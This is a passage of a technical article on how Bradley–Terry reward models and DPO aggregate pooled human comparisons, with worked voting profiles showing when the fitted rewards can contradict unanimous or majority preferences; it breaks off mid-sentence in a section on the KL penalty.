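# How Bradley–Terry reward learning and DPO can overrule unanimous and majority preferences

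## Pooled comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit and the two tests

Developers often use human comparisons to train a language model to give answers that people like. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer collects many such picks and fits a reward model to them, a function that gives each response a number. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model towards responses with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the language model before this stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the same comparisons using the language model's own probabilities.

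Both methods combine the judgements of many people, who may disagree, into one scale. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other ways to combine preferences, has tests for any procedure that does this. One basic test is that if everybody prefers response a to response b, a should get the higher reward. Another is that if the majority preferences on separate pairs form a consistent ranking, the rewards should follow it. The usual way of fitting rewards can fail both tests, depending on details of the data and the reward model.

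### From many people to one dataset

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard dataset, in which each record holds a prompt, the response an annotator preferred and the response they rejected. If an annotator ranked several responses, the developer usually splits the ranking into pairs. The fit does not use the annotator's identity.

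For a single prompt, n(a,b) is the number of records in which response a beat response b, and the win share w(a,b) is the fraction of voters who prefer a to b. A voter is usually a person but can also be a written principle, such as "prefer the less toxic response". Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) use the word in this wider sense in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, because some developers have a model judge responses against a list of principles.

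The practice is also used outside language models. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) discusses a kidney exchange project in which Freedman and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two patients should receive a kidney. The researchers pooled everyone's answers and fitted a single model to them, and an algorithm used the resulting ranking of patient profiles to help prioritize patients.

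The examples are four small profiles, where a profile is the list of all voters' rankings. In each, every voter compares every pair once. The notation a ≻ b means that a voter prefers a to b.

| Profile | Rankings, one voter each | w(a,b) | w(b,c) | w(a,c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pair | a ≻ b ≻ c; c ≻ a ≻ b | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Compromise | a ≻ b ≻ c; b ≻ a ≻ c; c ≻ a ≻ b | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
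| Favourite | a ≻ b ≻ c; a ≻ c ≻ b; b ≻ c ≻ a | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Cycle | a ≻ b ≻ c; b ≻ c ≻ a; c ≻ a ≻ b | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

### The Bradley–Terry fit

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each response a reward r and assumes that

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean a coin toss. A lead of 1.1 means that a wins about three times in four. The fit then looks for the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign turns this into a loss to minimize:

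L(r) = Σ n(a,b) · ln(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), summed over all ordered pairs (a,b).

Each record in which a beat b has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, when the two rewards are equal. The loss falls towards zero as a's reward rises above b's, and it grows almost in proportion to the gap when b's reward is higher. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change it.

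With two responses, the fit reproduces the data exactly, with a reward gap of ln(n(a,b)/n(b,a)). With three, it usually cannot, because the gap between a and c must equal the sum of the gaps between a and b and between b and c. In the Compromise profile, a beats b by 2 to 1 and b beats c by 2 to 1, so an exact fit would require a to beat c by 4 to 1, but the voters prefer a to c by only 2 to 1. Minimizing the loss yields rewards of about 0.47 for a, 0 for b and −0.47 for c. The fitted probability is then 0.61 for a over b and for b over c, and 0.72 for a over c, compared with a voter share of 0.67 for each pair. The rewards still rank the three responses in the majority's order in this profile.

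Sometimes no finite rewards minimize the loss. If a response wins every comparison it takes part in, for example, raising its reward always lowers the loss, so its fitted reward grows without bound. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, state the exact condition for finite rewards to minimize the loss, which they credit to Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957): however the responses are split into two groups, some response in each group must have beaten some response in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every response to every other. The best rewards are then unique up to an added constant. If no comparison links two groups, the data don't determine the difference in reward between them.

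*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes what happens when the chains break. If all voters report a ≻ b ≻ c, some rewards order every recorded comparison correctly, which statisticians call complete separation. Scaling up those rewards brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero but never to zero. If instead one voter reports a ≻ b ≻ c and another reports b ≻ a ≻ c, then a and b get equal rewards, while the reward of c, which never wins, falls without limit. This is called quasi-complete separation.

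One unanimous pair does not by itself cause this. In the Shared pair profile, both voters prefer a to b, but b beat c once and c beat a once, so the wins form a cycle. The fitted rewards are about 0.76 for a, 0 for c and −0.76 for b. The model gives b an 18% chance of beating a, although no voter prefers b.

Infinite rewards are a manageable problem when only the order matters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) handles them by accepting any ranking that finite rewards can produce while bringing the loss arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value.

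### Two readings of a disagreement

Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, describe two views of voting. In the first, some options really are better than others and each vote is a noisy estimate of their quality, which gives a reason to maximize a likelihood. In the second, people simply want different things and voting is a way to find a compromise.

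Maximum likelihood belongs to the noise view, where it has a long history. In the 18th century the marquis de Condorcet assumed that each voter orders any given pair of candidates correctly with some fixed probability above one half, and asked which ranking was most likely to be true given the votes. He solved the problem for two and three candidates. Two centuries later Peyton Young showed that, in general, the answer is the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes, which is also the outcome of a voting rule that John Kemeny had proposed. Bradley–Terry also assumes noisy votes, but in its model the probability of a mistake shrinks as the gap in quality grows.

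The two views can lead to very different judgments of the same reward. Suppose a beats b by 51 votes to 49, but b does far better than a against every other response, and the fit ranks b above a. If the votes are noisy measurements of one quality, it may well be sensible to infer that b is better and that a won narrowly by chance. If the votes express what people value, the fit has overruled the 51 people who preferred a.

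Pooled comparisons cannot settle which view is right. Halpern and colleagues point out that an even split on a pair can come from a population that is indifferent or from two camps with strong opposing preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues regard pooling as a leap of faith, because the noise model assumes a single decision maker who perceives imperfectly, while the data come from many people. Ge and colleagues argue that in AI alignment people can have legitimate differences of opinion, rooted in values or priorities, and that one should then judge a procedure by axioms, which are conditions its output must meet whatever the voters say. Axioms are also useful to someone who holds the noise view, because they show how badly the estimate can behave when the noise model is wrong, and it is hard to believe that the model is exactly right with many annotators and contested prompts.

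### The tests on small profiles

**Pareto optimality** requires the learned reward of a to be higher than that of b whenever every voter prefers a to b. In the Shared pair profile, this means r(a) > r(b), while c can rank anywhere. The other three profiles contain no unanimous pair, so the test does not constrain their rewards. When voters have labelled only some of the pairs, Hollender and Kraiczy count a pair as unanimous only if every voter labelled it and all chose the same option.

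Full agreement is rare among a large number of annotators but much more likely among three or four written principles. Halpern and colleagues defend the test as a minimal requirement, regardless of how often full agreement occurs, because every standard voting rule passes it in the classical setting.

**Pairwise majority consistency** requires the learned reward to reproduce the majority ranking if one exists. A majority ranking agrees with the strict majority on every pair, so there can be at most one. The Compromise profile has the majority ranking a ≻ b ≻ c, so the test requires r(a) > r(b) > r(c). The fitted rewards of 0.47, 0 and −0.47 satisfy this.

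A **Condorcet winner** is a response that a majority prefers to each other response in a one-on-one comparison. In the Compromise profile it is a, which beats b and c by two votes to one each, even though only one voter in three ranks it first.

**Majority winner.** A majority winner is a response that more than half of the voters rank first. In the Favourite profile, this is again a. The Favourite and Compromise profiles have exactly the same win shares, so they produce identical pooled data. A fit that uses only pair counts therefore cannot distinguish a response that a majority of voters rank first from one that a third rank first.

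A majority winner is always a Condorcet winner, because the majority who rank it first prefer it to every other response. The Compromise profile shows that the converse fails. The top response in a majority ranking is also a Condorcet winner, but a Condorcet winner can exist without a majority ranking, for instance when there are four responses and the other three beat one another in a cycle. A tie also rules out a majority ranking. If one voter has a ≻ b ≻ c and another has a ≻ c ≻ b, then a is the Condorcet winner, but b and c tie.

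A reward that reproduces a majority ranking is also Pareto optimal, because a unanimous preference is also a majority preference and the ranking must respect it. When no majority ranking exists, pairwise majority consistency requires nothing, but Pareto optimality may still require something. In the Shared pair profile, for example, a and c are tied, b and c are tied, and a is unanimously preferred to b. Pareto optimality does not imply pairwise majority consistency either. On the Compromise profile, any rewards pass the Pareto test, including rewards that put c on top.

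The Cycle profile is the classic example of a profile with no majority ranking. Two-thirds of voters prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a, even though each voter's own preferences are consistent. Rewards are numbers, so they cannot form a cycle, and any set of distinct rewards contradicts at least one majority. No procedure could pass a test that required agreement with all three majorities, so the definition exempts such profiles. The profile also has no Condorcet winner. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on each pair, although the voters split two to one.

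### Free rewards and rewards computed from features

So far the reward has been tabular, meaning that each response has its own number, which the fit can adjust without changing the others. With a tabular reward, if every pair is compared equally often, the fit ranks responses by Borda count, the sum of a response's win shares against all the others.

A table of rewards cannot score a response that nobody has compared, and a language model keeps producing new ones. Developers therefore use a feature-based reward, which turns each response into a list of numbers x and computes the reward from x with parameters that all responses share. Ge and colleagues study the simplest version, in which the reward is linear, r(a) = θ·x(a), where θ is the vector of parameters. This corresponds to removing the final layer of a pretrained language model, freezing the rest, and training one linear layer on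 top. Developers often train the layers underneath as well, so the linear case is a simplification, but it permits proofs.

A linear reward uses the same parameters θ for every response, so the rewards of some responses can constrain the rewards of others. If the features of b lie exactly halfway between those of a and c, then r(b) is always the average of r(a) and r(c), and no θ can rank b strictly first. The strength of the constraint depends on the number of responses and features. Hollender and Kraiczy note that a linear reward can produce any reward gaps between three responses in a plane, provided they do not lie on one line, just as a table with a separate reward for each response can. This is no longer true with a fourth response in the same plane, because there are then three independent gaps and only two parameters.

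Whether the best θ is finite again depends on disagreement. A single voter with linear preferences always gives separable data, so scaling up that voter's own θ drives the loss to zero. When two voters disagree about a and b, the loss contains one term that penalizes a large lead for a and another that penalizes a large lead for b. If disputed pairs cover all directions of the feature space, these terms keep the best θ finite.

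The restriction to linear rewards also affects the two tests differently. Even when each voter's own ranking is linear, there may be a majority ranking that no θ can produce, and pairwise majority consistency does not require the reward to match it in that case. Pareto optimality needs no such exception, because Ge and colleagues assume that each voter's ranking comes from some θ, and any one voter's θ respects every preference that all voters share. Some linear reward therefore always passes the Pareto test, even when the fitted reward fails it.

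## With a free reward for each response: unanimity holds, majorities can lose

With a tabular reward, any failure must come from the likelihood or from the choice of comparisons. When voters compare every pair equally often, the fit produces the Borda ranking, which guarantees Pareto optimality but not pairwise majority consistency. If voters skip some pairs, the fit can also violate Pareto optimality.

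Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind the Borda result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and they list Bradley and Terry (1952) and Ford (1957) among those who rediscovered it. These early authors assumed that the results came from the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption the modern version does not need. According to Halpern and colleagues, Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) came closest to the modern version in *Relationships Between Borda Voting and Zermelo Ranking*. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, then applied it to reward models trained on many people's comparisons.

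### From the loss to Borda count

Suppose each pair appears N times in the data. Raising r(a) a little lowers the loss of each record in which a beat c, at the rate 1 − σ(r(a) − r(c)). It raises the loss of each record in which c beat a, at the rate σ(r(a) − r(c)). At the minimum these effects cancel, which gives

Σ n(a,c) = Σ N · σ(r(a) − r(c)), with both sums over every response c other than a.

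The left side is the number of comparisons a won, and the right side is the number the model expects it to win. Dividing by N turns counts into win shares:

Σ w(a,c) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)).

The left side is now a's Borda count. In the Compromise profile, for example, a's two win shares of 2/3 add up to 1.33, and so do its fitted probabilities of 0.61 and 0.72.

To compare two responses, it helps to add 1/2 to both sides, as if a had also met itself and drawn. Since σ(0) = 1/2, the right side becomes a sum over all responses, a included, and the condition reads

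Borda(a) + 1/2 = f(r(a)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)) over all responses c.

The function f is the same for every response, and it strictly increases with t because each of its terms does. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count, which completes the proof.

The argument requires that some finite rewards minimize the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues remove the need to assume this by adding a penalty on squared rewards, (λ/2)·Σ r(a)², which ensures that exactly one set of rewards minimizes the loss. The penalty adds λt to f, which is still increasing, so the rewards still rank responses by Borda count. They also fitted rewards to artificial data in which responses are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal chance, so the average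 utility still equaled the number. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average utility.

Wins enter the equations only as each response's total. Two datasets with equal comparison counts and the same win totals therefore have the same fitted rewards, whichever opponents the wins came from. As a result, the fitted rewards can contradict the majority preference on a single pair.

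### Unanimity survives, sometimes by very little

Suppose each voter ranks the responses, and every voter ranks a above b. Then a's win share against b is 1, and b's win share against a is 0. For any third response c, every voter who prefers b to c also prefers a to c, so w(a,c) is at least as large as w(b,c). The Borda count is the sum of these win shares, so a's count exceeds b's by at least 1, and the fit gives a the higher reward.

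The unanimity result relies on each voter having consistent preferences. If every voter preferred a to b, b to both c and d, and both c and d to a, then b would win two comparisons per voter and a only one, so the fit would rank b above a despite the unanimous preference for a over b.

The proof also shows how small the lead can be. With m responses, f is a sum of m logistic curves, each with a slope of at most 1/4, so the slope of f is at most m/4. A difference of 1 in Borda count therefore guarantees a reward gap of at least 4/m. For three responses this minimum is 1.33, and the Shared pair profile has a gap of 1.52. For 100 responses the minimum is 0.04, and some profiles have a gap that small. If the voters split evenly on everything except that each of them ranks a directly above b, the fitted gap is 0.04 and the model puts the probability that a beats b at 51%. The fit passes the Pareto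 test, but the 51% is a poor measure of agreement because every voter prefers a to b.

### A majority winner in second place

Take 100 voters and three responses:

- 50 voters rank a ≻ b ≻ c
- 1 voter ranks a ≻ c ≻ b
- 49 voters rank b ≻ c ≻ a

A majority of 51 voters rank a first, so a is a majority winner. The majority ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c, because 99 voters prefer b to c. The Borda counts are 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 for a, 0.49 + 0.99 = 1.48 for b and 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50 for c. Solving the equations with c fixed at 0 gives rewards of 1.47 for b and 0.78 for a, so the fit ranks b first even though a majority prefers a.

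| Pair | Share of voters | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 51% | 33% |
| a over c | 51% | 69% |
| b over c | 99% | 81% |

The fit is off by 18 percentage points on every pair. It understates a's share against b and overstates a's share against c by the same amount, because it only has to match the sum of the two. If instead 41 voters prefer a to b, 61 prefer a to c and 89 prefer b to c, the Borda counts are still 1.02, 1.48 and 0.50. The fitted rewards are therefore the same, but now a majority of 59 prefers b to a. No method that uses only the Borda counts can put a first in one case and b first in the other.

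For three responses with the majority ranking a ≻ b ≻ c, comparing Borda counts gives the exact condition for b to overtake a:

w(b,c) > 2·w(a,b) + w(a,c) − 1.

When a wins both of its pairs with 51%, the right side is 0.53, so b needs only a 54 to 46 majority over c to overtake a, far less than the 99% in the example. Larger majorities for a are harder to overturn. If a wins both pairs with 60%, b needs more than 80% against c, and if a wins both with two-thirds, even a unanimous preference for b over c only produces a tie.

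*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three colours. Three voters rank blue ≻ red ≻ green and two rank red ≻ green ≻ blue. Red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so red gets the highest Bradley–Terry reward although three of the five voters rank blue first. The rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. Without green, the same voters give blue a lead over red of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, so adding green reverses the order even though nobody ranks it first or changes their mind about red and blue. With three responses, no smaller group of voters with complete rankings can produce a strict reversal.

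With more responses, larger majorities can lose. Suppose a share p of voters rank a first and b second, and everyone else ranks b first and a last. With m responses, a's Borda count is p(m − 1) and b's is (m − 1) − p, so b leads whenever p is below (m − 1)/m. With ten responses, 89 voters out of 100 can rank a first and the fit will still give b a higher reward. However, a Condorcet winner cannot come last, because its win share is above one half against every other response, which makes its Borda count above average.

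Some people would count this behaviour as a merit. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majority support, so it tends to select compromises and rank polarizing responses lower. In the 100-voter profile, b is the first or second choice of 99 voters, while 49 voters rank a last. They also report the classic objection that this can reward bland responses over distinctive ones. The five-colour-voter example shows a more practical problem, which is that whether b counts as the better compromise depends on which other responses are in the dataset. In reward learning, a sampling procedure usually decides that.

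The fit agrees with the majority on every pair if, whenever a majority prefers a to b, a also does at least as well as b against every third response. Then a's Borda count must be higher, so the reversal cannot occur. Data that follow the Bradley–Terry model have this property. So do the populations in a positive result by Siththaranjan and colleagues, where each voter's utility for a response is an average value plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent across responses and all follow the same distribution, then under a mild condition on their differences, both the fitted rewards and the pairwise majorities rank responses by average utility. The 100-voter profile is far from meeting these conditions, because voters place a either first or last and mostly agree about b and c.

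### Uneven counts do not cause the majority failures

Noothigattu and colleagues proved in 2020 that the majority failure extends beyond Bradley–Terry to other models in which a response with a reward lead of t wins with probability F(t). F is the logistic function in Bradley–Terry and the cumulative normal distribution in the Thurstone–Mosteller model. The theorem requires F to be strictly increasing, differentiable and strictly log-concave, meaning that ln F curves downwards everywhere. For every such F, there is a dataset with a majority ranking that the maximum likelihood rewards contradict. These majorities are counted over recorded comparisons, which need not come from equal numbers of voters.

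The proof starts from a dataset in which a wins 5 and loses 5 against each of b and c, while b beats c 100 times and loses once. By symmetry, the fit puts a's reward exactly halfway between those of b and c, so b is clearly above a. If a then gets a small enough surplus of wins against both b and c, it has a majority on both pairs, but b stays above a because the fitted rewards change continuously with the data. For Bradley–Terry, one extra win on each pair is small enough, since b's reward is still 1.22 higher than a's when a leads 6 to 5 on both.

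They also give a smaller example, in which a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2 and b beats c by 10 to 1. The Bradley–Terry rewards are 0 for a, 0.316 for b and −1.256 for c, so b ranks above a. Voters compared b with c eleven times and the other pairs five times each, which has left the impression that the uneven counts cause the failure. Ge and colleagues, for example, write that the 2020 results depend strongly on varying the number of comparisons between pairs, and contrast this with the failures they find when the counts are equal.

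That impression is wrong for tabular rewards, as the 100-voter profile already shows. The failure in the 2020 example also persists when every pair is compared equally often. Let 33 voters rank a ≻ b ≻ c, 17 rank b ≻ c ≻ a and 5 rank c ≻ b ≻ a, with each voter comparing every pair once. The win shares are the same as before, and the fitted rewards are about 1.20 for b, 1.04 for a and 0 for c. b's lead over a falls from 0.32 to 0.16. Noothigattu and colleagues place the normalized version of their example in the region where the Thurstone–Mosteller fit fails. Ge and colleagues mention, in the paragraph before their remark, that Borda count is not majority consistent, which implies the failure at equal counts.

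Siththaranjan and colleagues also published a case with equal counts. Response a has utility 10 for 60% of voters and 0 for the rest, b has utility 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and c has utility 2 for everyone. The 10% who give b utility 1 are among those who give a utility 0. So 60% of voters prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. Response a also has the highest average utility, at 6 compared with 2.8 for b and 2 for c. The fit still ranks b first, so a reader who cares about average welfare rather than majorities can also object to the result.

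To estimate how common such cases are, Noothigattu and colleagues drew the three win shares at random, uniformly between one half and one. Bradley–Terry contradicted the majority ranking in 16.6% of draws and Thurstone–Mosteller in 17.8%. For equal counts, the Borda condition gives an exact Bradley–Terry rate of 1/6, because b overtakes a with probability 1/12, c overtakes b with probability 1/12, and the two cannot happen together. This rate closely matches the simulated 16.6%, so uneven counts do not explain any of that figure. Neither percentage estimates how often these contradictions occur in human data, since real win shares are not uniform and some of the sampled combinations could not come from voters with consistent rankings.

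Uneven counts matter for a different property, which Noothigattu and colleagues call separability. If the fit ranks a above c in each of two datasets, it should also do so when they are pooled. In their counterexample, a beats c by 6 to 4 in both datasets, but c also beats b by 100 to 1 in the first, and b beats a by 100 to 1 in the second. Fitting each dataset separately puts a above c by 0.41, while fitting them together puts c above a by about 3.90. This reversal cannot happen to a Bradley–Terry fit if both datasets contain complete comparisons, because the pooled Borda counts are weighted averages of the separate ones.

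### Missing pairs can break unanimity

When the number of comparisons N(a,c) differs from pair to pair, the condition for the minimum becomes

Σ n(a,c) = Σ N(a,c) · σ(r(a) − r(c)).

Each response still wins as often as the model predicts, but the weights on the right-hand side now differ between responses, so no single function f works for all of them and the Borda proof fails.

Unanimity still holds when some responses appear more often than others, provided both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, such as a language model's own output. Halpern and colleagues state the Borda theorem for this case. The fit follows a weighted Borda count, in which common responses count for more as opponents, and the Pareto argument still works. However, the weights can determine whether the majority's favorite wins. If a and b are equally common in the 100-voter profile,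 a regains first place only when c appears less than 1/24 as often as either of them.

For arbitrary counts, Noothigattu and colleagues prove a Pareto theorem with demanding hypotheses. F must be strictly increasing, and the data must satisfy

- n(a,b) > n(b,a), and
- n(a,x) > n(b,x) and n(x,a) < n(x,b) for every other response x.

In words, a beat b more often than it lost to b, and against each third response a has both more wins and fewer losses than b. The theorem then gives r(a) ≥ r(b). Suppose instead that the fit had r(a) < r(b), and swap the two rewards. Every inequality in the list favours the swapped rewards, so their loss is lower and the original fit was not the minimum. For Bradley–Terry, the stronger conclusion r(a) > r(b) holds, because the conditions for a and b could not both hold with equal rewards.

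These hypotheses concern counts, not voters' opinions. Noothigattu and colleagues motivate them by arguing that if all voters value a above b and answer many questions, the inequalities should hold with high probability. That reasoning requires similar numbers of comparisons for a and b against each opponent. They also explain why they do not require the fit to respect every pair on which all the records agree. If a beat b 100 times, b beat c once and c beat a once, this rule would force all three rewards to be equal, although a has far more evidence in its favour than b.

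The following profile shows what can happen outside the theorem. It has 100 voters and four responses:

- 45 voters rank c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d
- 5 voters rank c ≻ a ≻ d ≻ b
- 45 voters rank a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c
- 5 voters rank a ≻ d ≻ b ≻ c

Suppose everyone prefers a to b, but the developer collects only comparisons of a with c, c with d, and b with d, and every voter answers all three. Voters split 50 to 50 on a and c, 50 to 50 on c and d, and 90 to 10 for b over d. Because the three pairs form a chain with no loops, the fit can reproduce every share exactly. It gives a, c and d the same reward and b a reward higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. The model therefore predicts that b would beat a 90% of the time, even though no voter prefers b to a.

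The comparisons with c distort the fit. Half of the voters rank c first and half rank it last, so a comparison with c shows which half a voter belongs to and nothing about the other response. Both a and d therefore look exactly as good as c, although everyone prefers a to d. As a result, b's win over d counts as a win over a response as good as a.

A developer might hope to fix this by adding some direct comparisons between a and b, all of which a would win. Another theorem by Noothigattu and colleagues guarantees that this helps. If F is strictly increasing, log-concave and differentiable, and the best rewards are unique, then an extra win for a over b never lowers a or raises b relative to any other response. But the help can be slow. With 100 comparisons on each of the original pairs, the lead of b over a falls as follows:

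| Added comparisons, all won by a | Lead of b over a |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.34 |

After 28 unanimous comparisons b is still ahead by a hair, and only the 29th puts a on top.

Under Hollender and Kraiczy's stricter reading of the Pareto test, this profile is not a violation, because most voters never compared a with b. A larger version is a violation. It replaces c with four responses that voters rank next to one another in c's old place, and does the same with d. Each voter compares a with each version of c, each version of c with one matching version of d, and each version of d with b. All 100 voters also compare a with b directly and choose a. No voter labels any pair twice. The indirect evidence now reaches b along four chains instead of one and outweighs the direct vote, so the fitted reward is 0.11 higher for b than for a. The voters labelled 13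 of the 45 possible pairs. If they had labelled all 45, a would have received the higher reward, by the Borda argument.

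## How near-unanimous comparisons gain weight in the likelihood

With a tabular reward and complete comparisons, the fit only has to match each response's total number of wins. A linear reward usually has far fewer parameters than there are responses, so improving the fit to one comparison can worsen the fit to another. A comparison's influence on the fit depends on how often voters made it, how lopsided the votes were and how much the two responses' features differ.

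### The pull of a pair

Suppose voters compare a and b N times and a wins a share w of those comparisons. If d = r(a) − r(b) is the reward gap, the pair contributes

N · [w · ln(1 + exp(−d)) + (1 − w) · ln(1 + exp(d))]

to the loss. The slope of this expression in d is N · (σ(d) − w), the predicted share minus the actual one, times the number of comparisons. With a linear reward, d = θ·(x(a) − x(b)), so the chain rule adds the feature difference as a factor. The pair's loss therefore falls fastest if θ moves in the direction

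pull = N · (w − σ(d)) · (x(a) − x(b)).

At the θ that maximizes the likelihood, the pulls of all pairs add up to zero. With a tabular reward, the special case in which each response has its own feature, this means that each response's expected wins equal its actual wins.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, derive the same product for reward models built on language models. In the final linear layer, the size of the gradient for one recorded choice is exactly the prediction error times the distance between the two responses' features. In the layers below, a similar product limits the size of the gradient if the features change smoothly with the parameters.

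A pair's pull is zero when the predicted share σ(d) equals the win share w, which happens when the gap d is ln(w/(1 − w)), the log-odds of w. The last two columns of the table give w − σ(d), the middle factor of the pull, at two gaps.

| Win share of a | Gap at which the pair stops pulling | w − σ(d) at a gap of 0 | w − σ(d) at a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.44 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
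| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 100% | unbounded | 0.50 | 0.05 |

At a gap of zero, a 99% pair pulls 49 times as hard as a 51% pair, and a unanimous pair pulls only 2% harder than a 99% pair. As the gap widens, the factor falls by the same amount for every pair, so the pairs with the smallest majorities change direction first. At a gap of 3, the 51% and 75% pairs pull towards smaller gaps, while the 99% and unanimous pairs still pull towards larger ones. Their pull is weak by then, but it continues until something balances it. The strength of a single comparison's pull never exceeds the length of its feature difference, however far the fit is from its target.

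Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object that a small increase in the win share near 100% raises these targets as much as a large increase near 50% does. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31 to the target, the same as going from 50% to 91%.

### When the logarithm changes the order

It is easy to conclude from the table that Bradley–Terry ranks responses by their average log-odds. On complete comparisons with tabular rewards it does not, because the fit follows the Borda count, in which a 99% win counts as 0.99, not 4.60. The following profile of 100 voters separates the two:

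- 59 voters rank a ≻ b ≻ c
- 1 voter ranks a ≻ c ≻ b
- 30 voters rank b ≻ a ≻ c
- 10 voters rank b ≻ c ≻ a

In one example, response a beats b in 60% of comparisons and c in 90%, while b beats c in 99%. The log-odds add up to 2.60 for a and 4.19 for b, so ranking by total log-odds would put b first. The win shares add up to 1.50 for a and 1.39 for b, and the fitted rewards follow that order, at 2.95 for a, 2.75 for b and 0 for c. The logarithm here affects how far apart the rewards are but not their order. Majority reversals on complete comparisons don't depend on the logarithm either, because they come from adding win shares.

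The confusion stems from a result by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who study a general training objective that averages a function of a response's win shares against random opponents. They prove that if this function is the log-odds, the objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO, but the proof assumes that the win shares follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. When they don't, as in the profile above, the response with the highest average log-odds can differ from the one that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks first.

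An example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the effects. Of four responses, the fourth beats each of the others in 75% of comparisons, the first beats the second in 99%, the second beats the third in 75%, and the third beats the first in 75%. They report that DPO with a weak penalty picks the first response, and they attribute this to the 99% win. But if the data contain every pair equally often, the exact Bradley–Terry rewards are 1.11 for the fourth response, 0.26 for the first, 0 for the third and −0.26 for the second. With their uniform reference policy and penalty strength of 0.1, the best policy would choose the fourth response about 5,000 times as often as the first. Ranking the responses by average log-odds would also put the fourth first. The reported choice must therefore have another cause, perhaps uneven sampling or incomplete training.

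When some pairs are compared more often than others, the logarithm can change the order. Suppose voters compare only three pairs, equally often, and a beats c in 80% of comparisons, c beats d in 80%, and b beats d in 99%. The pairs form a chain, so the fit reproduces every share exactly and the log-odds add up along the chain. This places a above d by 1.39 + 1.39 = 2.77 and b above d by 4.60, so b is 1.82 above a. If the fit added the margins over one half instead, a would lead d by 0.60 and b would lead d by only 0.49. A population in which everyone prefers a to b can produce these three shares, and for that population the logarithm reverses the correct order of a and b.

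Shared features can have the same effect. For example, suppose a linear reward has one feature for politeness and one for detail. The two responses to one prompt differ by one unit of politeness, and 99% of voters prefer the politer one. The two responses to another prompt differ by one unit of detail, and 75% prefer the more detailed one. The fitted parameters are 4.60 for politeness and 1.10 for detail. On a new prompt, a response with one more unit of politeness therefore gets a higher reward than a rival with three more units of detail, by 4.60 to 3.30. If the parameters were instead the vote shares' margins over one half, 0.49 and 0.25, the detailed response would win by 0.75 to 0.49. If the vote on politeness had been unanimous, its parameter would grow without limit during fitting, so one unit of politeness would eventually outweigh any given amount of detail.

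### One feature over many prompts

A reward with a single feature can only rank responses in the order of that feature or in reverse. Suppose the feature is length, and each prompt has two responses, one a unit longer than the other. The same number of voters judges each pair. On one prompt, 99% of voters prefer the longer response, and on each of 48 others, 51% prefer the shorter one.

The loss is convex in θ, so the fitted θ has the same sign as the total pull at θ = 0. At that point the model predicts 50% for every pair, and each pair pulls in proportion to w − 1/2. The single prompt contributes 0.49 towards longer responses, and the 48 others together contribute 0.48 towards shorter ones. The fitted θ is therefore positive, and the reward ranks the longer response first on all 49 prompts, against the majority on 48 of them. A 49th opposed prompt would produce a tie.

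Here θ is only 0.0008, because every reward gap equals θ and the fit matches the average share of voters who prefer the longer response, about 50.02%. Rewards this close would barely affect the language model. With ten opposed prompts instead of 48, θ is 0.14 and the predicted share is 54%, but the reward still contradicts the majority on ten of the eleven prompts.

Here too, the sign of θ depends on the margins, not the logarithm. The margins are 49 percentage points against one, so the single prompt outweighs 48 opposed ones. If the fit averaged log-odds, it would outweigh 114. If the feature differences or the numbers of comparisons vary, θ takes the sign of the sum of N · (w − 1/2) times the feature difference. A pair therefore counts double if its feature difference is twice as large or if voters judge it twice as often.

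### Complete agreement and the penalty for drifting

The main criticism by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues concerns what happens after the fit. RLHF chooses the policy (the language model's probabilities for its responses) that maximizes expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. A large τ should keep the policy close to the reference. The best policy satisfies

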